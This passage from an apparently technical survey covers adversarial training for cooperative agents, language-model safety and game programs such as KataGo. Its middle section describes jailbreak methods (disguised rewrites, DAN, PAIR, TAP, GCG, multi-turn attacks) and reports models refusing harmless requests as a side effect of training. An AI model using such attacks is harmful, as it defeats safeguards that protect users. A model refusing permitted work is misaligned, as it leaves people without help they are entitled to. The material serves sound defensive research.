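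The designer can also restrict the adversary to partners modelled on recorded cooperative play. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, do this with a method called GOAT. They first train a generative model on recorded games between simulated cooks. The model turns a short list of numbers into a policy. Similar lists produce similar partners, and some lists produce partners that combine habits from different recordings. The researchers then freeze the model, so the adversary can choose the list of numbers but can't change how the model turns it into behaviour.

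For each partner, the adversary's reward is the score the partner gets with a copy of itself minus the score it gets with the agent. Using the copy in place of an ideal teammate takes less compute than training one, but it can underestimate regret when the partner and its copy work together poorly, such as when two identical cooks get in each other's way.

The paper argues that the frozen model can't produce sabotage because it has learned only from cooperation. This is true of elaborate tricks like handshakes, but the paper's own experiment shows that the frozen model isn't enough by itself to prevent sabotage. When the adversary minimised the agent's reward instead of maximising regret, it kept choosing partners that gave low scores, including one that stood still in a corner. When it maximised regret, it moved from one kind of partner to another as the agent improved, and the resulting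 agent did better.

Chaudhary and colleagues also tested their agents with 40 people, who each played six rounds of Overcooked, one with each of six kinds of agent. In the harder of two kitchens, where players could choose between onion and tomato soup, GOAT scored 38% more than the best earlier method. In the other kitchen, the two methods' scores did not differ significantly, perhaps because both were close to the best possible score. None of the agents had played with these people before, so the test shows how they cope with strangers. But it covers only two kitchens, and the method depends on recordings good enough to train the model, because the adversary can't prepare the agent for behaviour the model hasn't learned to produce.

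*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) lets the adversary choose how often the agent meets each kind of partner. In tests that included cooperative cooking, agents trained this way were more robust than those trained by self-play or fictitious play. The choice of partners matters a lot here too, because if the designer includes one who ruins every game, an adversary that minimises reward will always choose that partner.

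World models can reduce the number of real games needed to train partners. CoMeDi needs samples of self-play, cross-play and mixed play, and each new partner needs more data as the group grows. Loo and colleagues instead train a model of the game and use it to simulate play from any situation. They start simulated self-play from situations that arose in cross-play, so each partner practises finishing the task there and has less reason to sabotage it. This makes separate mixed play unnecessary, and the number of real games needed grows only in proportion to the size of the group. The method probably doesn't help in the one-step game where CoMeDi failed, because that game has no later situations to start from.

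Lauffer and colleagues also mention Ruhdorfer and colleagues' unsupervised partner design as another 2025 attempt to extend adversarial training to cooperation with unfamiliar partners.

### What the rationality requirement leaves out

A rational adversary can still be a bad partner. In the stag hunt, hunting hare is a best response to someone who hunts hare, so the requirement allows it. The adversary does so, the agent learns to do the same, and both earn 2 instead of 4, as in plain zero-sum training. Lauffer and colleagues found the same problem in chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the worst outcome is that neither swerves. Driving straight on is a best response to someone who always swerves, so their rational adversary always drove straight on and the agent learned to swerve. The requirement rules out behaviour that is not a best response to any partner, but the adversary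 may still act on a belief about the agent that is plainly wrong.

It also leaves room for some sabotage in longer games. As Wang and colleagues point out, a best response only has to be good in the situations that it and its partner reach. The robot chef could be a best response to a teammate who keeps away, because it would never shut down with that teammate. Rational policy gradient may often avoid this in practice, since agents that explore will sometimes come close enough to trigger the shutdown during training. ROTATE's rule addresses this kind of sabotage directly, but doesn't require a partner to be a best response to anybody.

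That difference matters for partners who make mistakes. Take another of Lauffer and colleagues' games, again with one payoff for both players:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

E is the best choice against either row, so a rational adversary always plays it. The agent then earns 1 whatever it does, so it may learn to always play A. If it does, it gets 0 when a real partner plays D by mistake. A plain adversary plays C and D, and the agent's safest reply is an even mix, which earns at least 0.45. In this game, training against sabotage would have helped prepare the agent for an ordinary human error.

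Partners who make mistakes are common, so a designer who uses the rationality requirement probably needs to add some to training. Loo and colleagues describe one method, Fictitious Co-Play, which includes earlier, less skilled versions of each partner. Another option is risk-averse training, which helped agents in Overcooked when their partners sometimes took a fixed action.

The requirement also excludes partners who really are hostile. Every agent in the STORM comparison scored zero against the unrestricted attack, including those trained with rational adversaries. No training could have prevented this, because an agent there earns nothing without a willing partner. But an agent that can work alone, or has other teammates, can limit the damage if it has learned to recognise hostility. The Byzantine training in the previous section teaches this by making hostility one possibility among several,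 so the agent also keeps practising with cooperative teammates.

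## Training language models against an attacker

A few users try to make chatbots produce something harmful. Developers train language models to refuse such requests, and attackers look for wordings, known as *jailbreaks*, that get past the training. The developers then train the models on those wordings, and the attackers look for new ones.

An adversary can speed up this cycle. An attacker language model writes prompts, a defender model answers them, and a third model acts as judge. The defender can fail by giving harmful help or by refusing a harmless request, such as how to "kill" a program on a Linux computer. Training has to penalise both failures, because a model that refused every request would be safe but useless.

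### One model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. Each round starts from a simple request, either harmful or harmless. The attacker rewrites a harmful request to make its purpose less obvious, or a harmless one to make it look suspicious. The defender then answers the rewritten request without seeing the original. Before rewriting or answering, each role writes out its reasoning, which the other never sees.

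The judge decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender gains or loses one reward for the harmfulness of its answer and another for refusing or complying correctly. If each is worth 1, the main outcomes are:

| Request | Answer | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmful help | −2 | 2 |
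| Harmless | Helpful answer | 2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

This part of the game is zero-sum. Both roles also get a small reward for using the right format, and the attacker gets more reward if its prompt keeps the intent of the original request.

Liu and colleagues prove that in an idealised version of the game, a defender at a Nash equilibrium answers every prompt safely. In that version, an unsafe answer earns the defender −1 and a safe one earns at least 0, so a defender can guarantee itself at least 0 by always refusing. If the equilibrium defender answered some prompt unsafely, the attacker could send that prompt every time, and the defender would earn −1. The defender would then do better by always refusing, so its policy could not have been part of an equilibrium.

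This is the security-value argument again. It shows only that the defender is safe at equilibrium, according to the judge, and training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. The proof also assumes that the defender always gives the same answer to a given prompt, whereas language models usually pick their words partly at random. For a random defender, the same argument limits only the average reward on each prompt, so the defender could still occasionally give an unsafe answer.

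### Training both sides or only one

An attacker that trains against a fixed defender gains little from varying its attacks, because an attack that works once will keep working. Liu and colleagues classified about 250 attacks from late in training and found that 86% of this attacker's prompts relied mainly on one tactic, surrounding the request with a detailed context. When the defender was also learning, no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

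A defender trained alone on a fixed set of attacks soon handled those attacks almost perfectly, but did worse than the jointly trained defender on attacks from outside its training. The next table gives results, in percentages, for a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters. The first three columns of figures show how often it gave harmful answers in three collections of disguised harmful requests. The fourth shows how often it complied with harmless requests written to look like attacks, and the last shows its win rate against GPT-4o on ordinary instructions.

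| Training | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | Complied when harmless | Ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.9 | 74.2 | 13.1 | 99.2 | 36.9 |
| Defender only | 9.4 | 51.4 | 8.3 | 98.3 | 22.5 |
| Joint | 5.4 | 27.2 | 4.6 | 95.5 | 21.0 |
| Defender only, plus ordinary conversations | 12.2 | 50.5 | 8.4 | 98.8 | 35.5 |
| Joint, plus ordinary conversations | 8.0 | 37.2 | 6.4 | 96.9 | 38.1 |

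Joint training nearly halved the rate of harmful answers compared with training the defender alone. But both methods made the model much worse at following ordinary instructions. Adding examples of ordinary conversation to the training fixed this but lost some of the extra safety.

Joint training had an even smaller advantage in a Qwen model half the size. With the added conversations, that model gave harmful answers to 49% of WildJailbreak prompts after joint training and 57% after defender-only training, but to about 16% of HarmBench prompts after either method. The simple requests used in training also came from WildJailbreak, so the training may transfer more easily to that test than to the others.

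#### Refusing too much

Joint training had a worse side effect on a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. Without hidden reasoning, the trained model gave harmful answers to only 2.4% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts, but it complied with only 52.8% of the harmless requests that looked like attacks, down from 98.4% before training.

Liu and colleagues credit hidden reasoning for the increase from this 52.8% to 93.6% with their full method, but the full method also includes the ordinary conversations. Hidden reasoning alone raised compliance to 85.2%, so it accounts for about four-fifths of the improvement. It made much less difference in the larger Qwen model, which rarely refused harmless requests anyway.

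A safety score alone can be very misleading. Latent adversarial training, a rival method, made the same Llama model refuse nearly every harmful request, but it also cut compliance on one set of plain harmless questions from 92.4% to 0.4%.

#### The cost of sharing one model

Using one model for both roles saves memory, but what it learns in one role can carry over to the other. When asked to rewrite a request, the Llama attacker refused 25% of the time, while the Qwen attackers refused about 0.1% or less. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Llama's existing tendency to refuse too much.

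The finished defender has also practised writing attacks, so the researchers recommend extra safeguards for anyone who releases such a model. These include instructing the model to reject the prompts that put it in the attacker's role and running a separate filter on its output.

### Why an attacker might settle for gibberish

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that the game between attacker and defender isn't really zero-sum. An attacker that earns whatever the defender loses can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which lowers the defender's reward without revealing any harmful knowledge. Similarly, a cook who keeps the onions from its partner lowers the team's score without revealing a weakness in the partner.

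Their system, AdvGame, trains the defender to *deflect* harmful requests, which means engaging with the topic and offering safe, related information. Suppose the defender earns 1 for deflecting a harmful request and 0 for anything else. The table compares a zero-sum attacker with the one in AdvGame:

| Answer to a harmful request | Defender | Zero-sum attacker | AdvGame attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
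| Safe deflection | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful help | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zero-sum attacker earns the same reward whether the defender gives harmful help or gibberish, so it will learn to provoke whichever is easier. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. To win, the attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other.

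How far this criticism applies depends on the judge. Self-RedTeam's judge would presumably label gibberish as neither harmful nor a refusal. Under the rewards in the earlier table, the attacker would then get 0 for gibberish in reply to a harmful request, compared with 2 for harmful help. It would get −2 for gibberish in reply to a harmless request, the same as for a helpful answer. These rewards would therefore encourage the attacker to look for real failures, even though the game is zero-sum.

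But these rewards don't encourage the defender to answer harmless requests well, only to answer them. This may be why Self-RedTeam needed ordinary conversations to keep its models useful.

### How AdvGame works

AdvGame uses separate models for the attacker and defender. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is bound to be unsafe as a defender. Separate models also let them choose an attacker that doesn't refuse to write attacks. For the Llama experiments, the attacker was a version of the model that others had modified to remove its tendency to refuse.

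The judge compares pairs of texts instead of scoring each one separately, because language models are better at choosing between two answers than at giving consistent scores. Each round has six steps:

1. The attacker writes two versions of a request.
2. The judge checks that each version keeps the meaning of the original. A version that doesn't can never win.
3. The defender answers each remaining version twice.
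4. The judge picks the better answer in each pair, which is the better deflection if the request is harmful and the more helpful answer if it is harmless.
5. The judge then compares the two versions by the better answer to each, using the opposite standard.
6. Both models learn to make the winning texts more likely and the losing ones less likely.

The last step uses *direct preference optimisation*. If w is the winning text, l the losing one, π the model in training and π₀ the original model, the loss to minimise is

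−ln σ( β [ ln(π(w)/π₀(w)) − ln(π(l)/π₀(l)) ] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and β is 0.1. Before training, π equals π₀ and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If the winning text becomes twice as likely and the losing one half as likely, the loss falls to 0.63. The comparison with π₀ keeps both models close to the original, and so to readable text.

During training, the prompts and answers come from a moving average of each model's recent parameters. This resembles fictitious play, but it averages network parameters and gives recent versions more weight.

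### Safety and usefulness

Paulus and colleagues compared AdvGame with Self-RedTeam on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. DAN is a set of prompts that ask the model to act as a character without rules, and Arena-Hard measures the quality of answers to difficult but ordinary requests. The figures are percentages, and lower is better in the first three numeric columns.

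| Model and training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Complied when harmless | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 | 100.0 | 55.5 |
| Qwen, Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| Qwen, AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 94.4 | 61.3 |
| Llama, original | 25.0 | 58.6 | 49.3 | 98.8 | 33.6 |
| Llama, Self-RedTeam | 14.9 | 11.5 | 32.3 | 72.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama, AdvGame | 7.4 | 6.4 | 42.0 | 69.9 | 41.0 |

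AdvGame made Qwen much safer and slightly more useful, though unnecessary refusals rose slightly. The results for Llama were mixed. AdvGame hardly helped against DAN, whereas three other defences on a similar Llama model allowed harmful answers to DAN at most 1% of the time. After AdvGame training, Llama also refused or deflected about three in ten harmless requests that looked like attacks. Paulus and colleagues suggest that the Llama attacker was too weak to write enough convincing examples of such requests.

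The 72.8% for Self-RedTeam on Llama is far below the 93.6% its developers measured. Paulus and colleagues trained the model themselves from the public code and used a different judge, so the two papers' figures aren't directly comparable.

#### Attacks that adapt to the defender

The prompts in those tests were fixed in advance, but a real attacker can revise a prompt after seeing the model's reply. Two automated attacks that do this, PAIR and TAP, succeeded on 45% and 49% of harmful requests against the original Qwen model. Self-RedTeam lowered those figures to 37% and 40%, and AdvGame to 7% and 10%.

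A third attack, GCG, uses the defender's internal calculations to search for text strings that need not be readable. It succeeded 25% of the time against AdvGame and 23% against Self-RedTeam, compared with 62% against the original model. AdvGame's attacker writes readable prompts, so its defender was not trained against unreadable strings.

Liu and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks. One that spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation still succeeded on 80% of requests against their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, down from 88%. Self-RedTeam trains on single prompts, which may explain why it helped so little against this attack. Adaptive attacks are a harder test than fixed prompts because they adjust to the model being tested. Littman trained a fresh challenger against each soccer policy for the same reason.

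### What made the difference

AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam in several ways at once, so its better scores don't show that the zero-sum reward was at fault. Paulus and colleagues tested some of the differences separately on Qwen:

| Version of AdvGame | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Attacker learns only the format | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
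| Judge scores answers one at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| No moving average | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

None of these versions restores the attacker's zero-sum reward. The closest comparison is between Self-RedTeam and a version of AdvGame that also learns from scores but keeps the swapped reward and separate models. On Qwen, the AdvGame version gave harmful answers to 14.9% of HarmBench prompts and 22.3% of WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 16.8% and 41.1% for Self-RedTeam. Either the reward or the separate models could explain the difference. These experiments therefore don't test the argument about gibberish, though it is plausible.

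Training the attacker to succeed also mattered less than the other two features. Training against an attacker that had learned only to write in the right format produced a defender almost as good on HarmBench but clearly worse on the other two tests.

This makes some sense, because the defender moves second. A poker player has to randomise to avoid being predictable, but the defender sees the whole prompt before it answers. If the prompt makes clear whether the request is harmful, the best answer doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends it. A better attacker mainly changes which prompts the defender practises on. Practising on difficult prompts is still valuable, since no model can train on every possible prompt. But a varied collection from a weaker attacker can provide some of that practice.

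### Competing to improve reasoning

Other researchers train language models on zero-sum games to make them more capable in general. Readers can easily mistake their results for evidence of robustness because the training looks very similar.

In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) have one model act as both a challenger, which writes instructions, and a solver, which follows them. In the zero-sum version, the challenger's reward for an instruction is the negative of the solver's average score on it. This rewards the challenger for impossible tasks as well as useful ones. After 1,000 rounds, one of its instructions was for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using a single scuba tank.

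Play sometimes degenerated into nonsense. With one scoring model, the solver learned to answer most instructions with Python code, whether or not this helped. Kuba and colleagues therefore added a score for the quality of the exchange to both players' rewards, so the game is no longer zero-sum. They found that training could then continue more or less indefinitely.

The main test compared each trained model's answers with those of the original 3-billion-parameter Llama model. A model no better than the original would win a third of these comparisons, because ties count separately. The zero-sum version won 40.1%, the version with the quality score won 40.6%, and a model trained on ordinary instruction data won 40.9%. Self-play did about as well as training on instruction data, but the half-point difference between the two self-play versions is little evidence that the quality score made the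 final model better.

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses games with fixed rules, so the winner doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. One model plays both sides of tic-tac-toe, a small poker game called Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation. One side of a game can be easier to win from than the other, so the method keeps a separate average result b for each game and side, and the model learns from R − b, where R is the result of the current game. Suppose a win is worth 1, and the first player in tic-tac-toe averages 0.3 and the second −0.3. A win then counts as 0.7 for the first player and 1.3 for the second. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning.

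Self-play on all three games raised the average score of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters from 34.0% to 44.5% on eight tests, mainly of mathematics and science. Training the model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised its score only to 39.7%. A Llama model that had already learned to follow instructions improved much less, from 23.9% to 25.9%. Training against a fixed opponent also helped less than self-play. The model's win rate against one such opponent rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores levelled off once it had found ways to exploit that opponent.

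*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) expands this approach by having language models write new zero-sum games. A second model writes its own version of each game from the same rules, and the researchers reject the game if the two versions ever give different results. This produced 26 new games. Imitating a larger model's games raised the same Qwen3 model's average score on 13 reasoning tests from 45.5% to 62.5%, and self-play then added 2.4 points, bringing it to 64.9%. In three other models, self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points.

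#### Skill, robustness and cooperation

A higher mathematics score doesn't measure a model's exploitability, which is how much a hostile opponent could win from it. SPIRAL's model won between 50% and 52% of games against a slightly earlier copy of itself throughout training, but this is also a poor measure of exploitability because both copies may share the same weaknesses. Kuhn poker is small enough that exploitability can be calculated exactly, so this test would be easy to add.

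The effect on cooperation is also uncertain. SPIRAL and GameSmith both treat negotiation as zero-sum, so no agreement can raise both players' rewards. A model trained this way might learn to treat negotiations as contests even when both sides could gain. Or its better reasoning might help it find agreements that benefit both. The main experiments in the two papers measure neither effect, and Liu, Yu and colleagues leave cooperative games to future work. A direct test would compare how the same model plays the stag hunt with partners it hasn't trained with, before and after competitive training.

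## Testing a trained policy with newly trained opponents

A policy that beats every adversary from its own training may have learned to beat only those adversaries. A better test is to freeze the policy and train a new opponent solely to beat it. Littman did this with simple soccer players in 1994. The same test has since exposed serious weaknesses in programs that play far better than any human.

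Once a policy is frozen, its moves are part of how the environment responds, so the attacker faces an ordinary single-agent problem and can use any standard learning algorithm. Testing a frozen policy is fair because a security strategy keeps its guarantee even against an opponent who knows it in advance.

### What the test can prove

Let v be the value of a zero-sum game, π the frozen policy, u its average payoff and σ̂ the opponent that training produced. Then

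exploitability of π = v − min over σ of u(π, σ) ≥ v − u(π, σ̂)

The inequality holds because the trained opponent can't reduce the policy's expected payoff more than the best possible opponent can. A successful attack therefore gives a lower bound on exploitability. In Go, if the players take each colour equally often, an optimal player wins at least half its games against anyone. A program that loses 97% of such games has an exploitability of at least 0.47 wins per game.

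A failed attack does not by itself show that a policy is robust. In the two-by-two game from the first section, always playing row 1 has an exploitability of 8/7, because it earns −1 against column 2. But a poor learner might settle on column 1, against which row 1 earns 3. The lower bound would then be 1/7 − 3, which is negative and therefore uninformative, since exploitability is never below zero.

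### Winning by falling over

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues ran this test in *Adversarial Policies* (2019) on simulated robots that play contact sports. The robots had trained for at least 680 million steps against earlier versions of their opponents, while each new opponent trained for 20 million steps.

In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The normal blocker won 47% of games. The attacker, playing as the blocker, won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

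To find out why, the researchers hid the attacker's position from the runner. The blinded runner won 99% of its games against the attacker, although it did worse than before against the normal blocker. The attack therefore depended on the runner seeing the attacker's position. Unfamiliar behaviour alone doesn't explain the attacker's success, because opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games.

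Retraining the runner against the attacker cut the attacker's wins to about 10%, but the runner forgot how to play against the normal blocker. Retraining against both opponents mostly prevented this. Gleave and colleagues then trained new attackers against both retrained runners. These attackers won at least as often as the first one had, but they used a different method, lying on the ground so that the runner tripped over them.

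### A weak player that beats KataGo

These robots were not especially skilled. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a stronger player has similar weaknesses, using KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search explores how the game might continue. The number of *visits* measures how much KataGo searches before each move.

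The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained attacker would lose every game to the full program and learn little, so it started against early versions of KataGo that did no search and moved on to stronger versions once it won often enough.

The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the computer rules. The researchers then barred KataGo from such passes, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games in a new test. A second attacker, trained against the patched program, exploited a different weakness. This attacker won 97% of games against ordinary KataGo with 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

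The second attacker lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Human amateurs easily beat the attacker but lose to KataGo, so the three form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Timbers and colleagues worked on a similar method, *approximate best response*, at the same time as Wang and colleagues. According to Wang and colleagues, the attacker trained with this method beat a copy of AlphaZero, another self-play program, in 90% of games when AlphaZero played without search and in 65% when it searched with 800 visits.

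People can use the ring attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and used it to win over 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot. It worked even when the bot started with nine extra stones. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the champion Ke Jie described beating top programs with messy, apparently incompetent moves, again with a nine-stone handicap.

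In ordinary play, the human gets the handicap. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026. But *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) explains that Shin had a two-stone start, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds a move. We can therefore infer little about a program's worst-case performance from its strength in normal games.

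### Three attempts to defend KataGo

Go should be a good setting for building a robust program because it is zero-sum, each player has a limited set of legal moves, and the ring attack is easy to explain to a novice. Tseng, McLean and colleagues studied three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) and trained new attackers against each.

#### Training on known attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of self-play games from ring positions, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. This cut the original attacker's win rate to 0%, but Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker further and brought its win rate back up to 92%. The paper's introduction gives the 92% figure without the amount of search KataGo used. In the detailed results, a retrained ring attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits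 and 27% at 65,536.

They also found a new weakness, which they call the *gift attack*. KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones, as if it could then capture one back. But the recapture would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid, so a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead survives. The mistake is strange because KataGo's network receives a list of the moves this rule forbids. The attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, a setting at which it still plays at a superhuman level.

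The developers then added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May 2024, the ring attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's from 91% to 0%. But a new ring attacker, trained against the updated program, won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

#### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The second defence trained the defender and the attacker in turn. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. A new attacker then trained against the improved defender. After nine rounds, the defender beat all the attackers it had trained against, losing only a few percent of games at moderate search levels.

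For the final test, the researchers trained attackers that had no access to the defenders from earlier rounds. One started from a version of the original attacker from before it discovered the ring attack. After training with less than 5% of the compute used to train the final defender, it won 81% of games against that defender at 512 visits. Another passed on its first few turns, for no obvious reason, and won 91%. Both had found new versions of the ring attack.

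#### A different network

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer and so might have difficulty recognising a ring that stretches across the board. A *vision transformer* can directly combine information from any parts of the board, however far apart. Tseng and colleagues trained one by self-play until it reached roughly the level of top professionals.

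A retrained ring attacker beat the trained policy in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo and loses to amateurs, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) had more success with a network that mixes the two designs. Starting from 24 openings that already contained rings, the original attacker beat a purely convolutional network in 70% of games and the mixed network in 24%. This shows that the mixed network judges those positions better, but they didn't train a new attacker against it. KataGo's first defence also did very well against the old attacker, so this result doesn't establish that the mixed network would withstand a new one.

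The same pattern appears outside Go. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), a defender protected a simulated humanoid robot from false data by checking for implausible changes in position. A later attack falsified the robot's reported progress slowly enough to stay under that check's speed limit.

### What more search buys

The table gives each attacker's win rate, in percent, when the defending program searches more or less before each move.

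| Defender | Attacker | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attacker | – | 65 | 27 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Newer ring attacker | – | 75 | 56 |
| After nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | – | 59 | 42 |
| After nine rounds | New attacker, early start | 81 | 4 | – |
| After nine rounds | New attacker, passes first | 91 | 5 | – |

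Search helps against every attacker, but much more against some than others. It nearly stops the two new attackers at 4,096 visits, while the last attacker in the series still wins 42% of games at 65,536 visits. The original attacker won 72% of 50 games against undefended KataGo even when KataGo used ten million visits, which can take over an hour for a single move on a good home computer.

The attackers used 600 visits in these tests, slightly more than a defender with 512, but this extra search doesn't fully explain their wins. The two new attackers and the gift attacker still won between 13% and 29% of games when they used no search.

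### Measuring robustness by cost

Since none of these defences stopped every attack, it is useful to measure how much compute a successful attack takes. Tseng and colleagues define *training-compute robustness* as the least compute needed to train an attacker that wins a chosen share of games while using no more compute per move than the defender. Dividing this by the defender's training compute gives a relative figure. For an attacker that wins half its games, the relative figure can't exceed 1, because repeating the defender's training would produce an equal player.

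Any attack that works gives an upper bound on this kind of robustness, since a cheaper one may exist. The bound also depends on which costs the researchers count. They measure compute in GPU-days, where one GPU-day is a day's work by a single V100 processor. The attacker that won 81% of games took 1,401 GPU-days, which can be compared with three different totals:

| Cost counted for the defender | GPU-days | Attack as a share |
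|---|---|---|
| All training, including KataGo's original self-play | 28,296 | 5% |
| Everything after the original self-play, including attackers | 6,615 | 21% |
| Updating the defender over nine rounds | 282 | 497% |

The 5% figure shows how little compute someone needs to attack the finished program. A developer deciding whether to run another round of the defence also needs to know that training attackers for the defender to learn from took 18 times as much compute as updating the defender.

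*Inference-compute robustness* measures how quickly a defender's win rate against an attacker rises as the defender searches more, compared with how quickly it rises against a copy of the defender whose search stays fixed. Every defended program needed more search to beat the strongest attackers than to beat its own copy.

They also propose a standard that doesn't depend on compute. A program is *human-robust* if it never makes a losing mistake that a person of ordinary skill would reliably avoid. All the defended programs fail this standard, because an amateur would capture the small group inside the ring before the ring was in danger.

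### Why the weakness survives

This is partly because self-play with neural networks only approximates best responses. It can settle in a *local equilibrium*, where neither side gains from a small change to its policy but a very different policy would win. Gleave and colleagues expect newly trained attackers to succeed even then, because the attackers start far from the policies that self-play has reached.

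Self-play may also provide too little variety. If both copies of a program misjudge rings in the same way, neither tries to capture one, so neither learns to defend one. The transformer learned from its own games and developed the same weakness, which fits this explanation. But variety alone doesn't seem to be enough, since nine rounds of ring attacks didn't prepare the defender for the next one. League and population training might supply more varied opponents, but Tseng and colleagues leave those methods to future work.

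That failure suggests the network doesn't learn a general rule for rings. The attacks differ in details that hardly matter to a human defender, such as the size and shape of the group inside the ring, but the program has to learn to handle each version separately. KataGo's developer suggested that convolutional networks judge whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails for larger groups. The convolutional design is an unlikely cause, though, because the transformer also lost, and it misjudged a ring even on an 11-by-11 board, where the distances are short. A much deeper transformer or another design might still do better.

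These explanations could both be true, since self-play may produce a poor rule for judging groups and then fail to produce the opponents that would correct it. No experiment here tests them separately.

None of this contradicts the minimax theorem, which guarantees that an exact security strategy earns at least the value of the game, on average, against any opponent. KataGo played full-sized Go well on average, but it was never an exact solution. On 8-by-8 boards, where its developer considers the game tentatively solved, the attackers never won with a ring or gift attack. This only weakly supports the idea that near-exact play removes the weakness, because small boards leave less room for rings and the attackers had little practice on them.

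### How to test a claim of robustness

A good test uses several new attackers trained from different starting points. In Tseng and colleagues' tests, the attacker with the early start levelled off and won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. The last attacker in the series won 59% against the same defender. Testing with only the first of these would have made the defender look nearly safe at that setting. Starting points also affect which weaknesses an attacker finds. The gift attack came from an attacker that had not yet learned about rings, while those that started from ring attackers found more ring attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests language-model agents in a similar way, searching for new attacks against whatever defence is in place.

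Training an attacker tends to reveal one way to win, so it helps to also search for many different weaknesses. Samvelyan developed a search method called MADRID and used it on TiZero, a program that plays simulated football. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells. For each cell, it looks for starting situations with the ball there in which TiZero does much worse than a comparison policy would, then makes small changes to find worse ones. This produced a map of TiZero's weaknesses, including trouble with the offside rule. But MADRID can find only mistakes that one of its comparison policies avoids.

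The tester should report how much compute went into the attack and the defence, and how much search each side used. Without these figures, readers can't tell whether an attack failed because the defender is strong or because the attacker trained too briefly, or whether it succeeded simply because the attacker is a better player. Training the transformer's attacker, including the original ring attacker it started from, took 4.7 times as much compute as training the transformer. That attack is weaker evidence that exploits can be found with little compute than the one that took 5% of its target's compute. Both attackers could also query the defender's network on any position, which a real opponent might be unable to do.

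A policy trained to resist attackers also needs to be tested against ordinary opponents. The runner that learned to resist one attacker seemed much more robust, but it had become much worse against the normal blocker. The Go defender declined much less. After nine rounds it was 107 rating points weaker than the KataGo version it started from, which beat it in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits. That is a modest loss for a program that remains superhuman, but a user who never faces an attacker would be better off with the original.

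If the task involves cooperation, the tester should also pair the agent with partners from separate training runs. A partner can cause trouble without trying to, as the Overcooked agents with different habits did, and tests with hostile attackers can miss this. The attackers are still needed alongside cross-play, because separately trained agents can share a weakness. KataGo beat two separately trained programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, but Wang and colleagues found that the ring attack works on both of them too, so those wins don't show how well KataGo handles rings.

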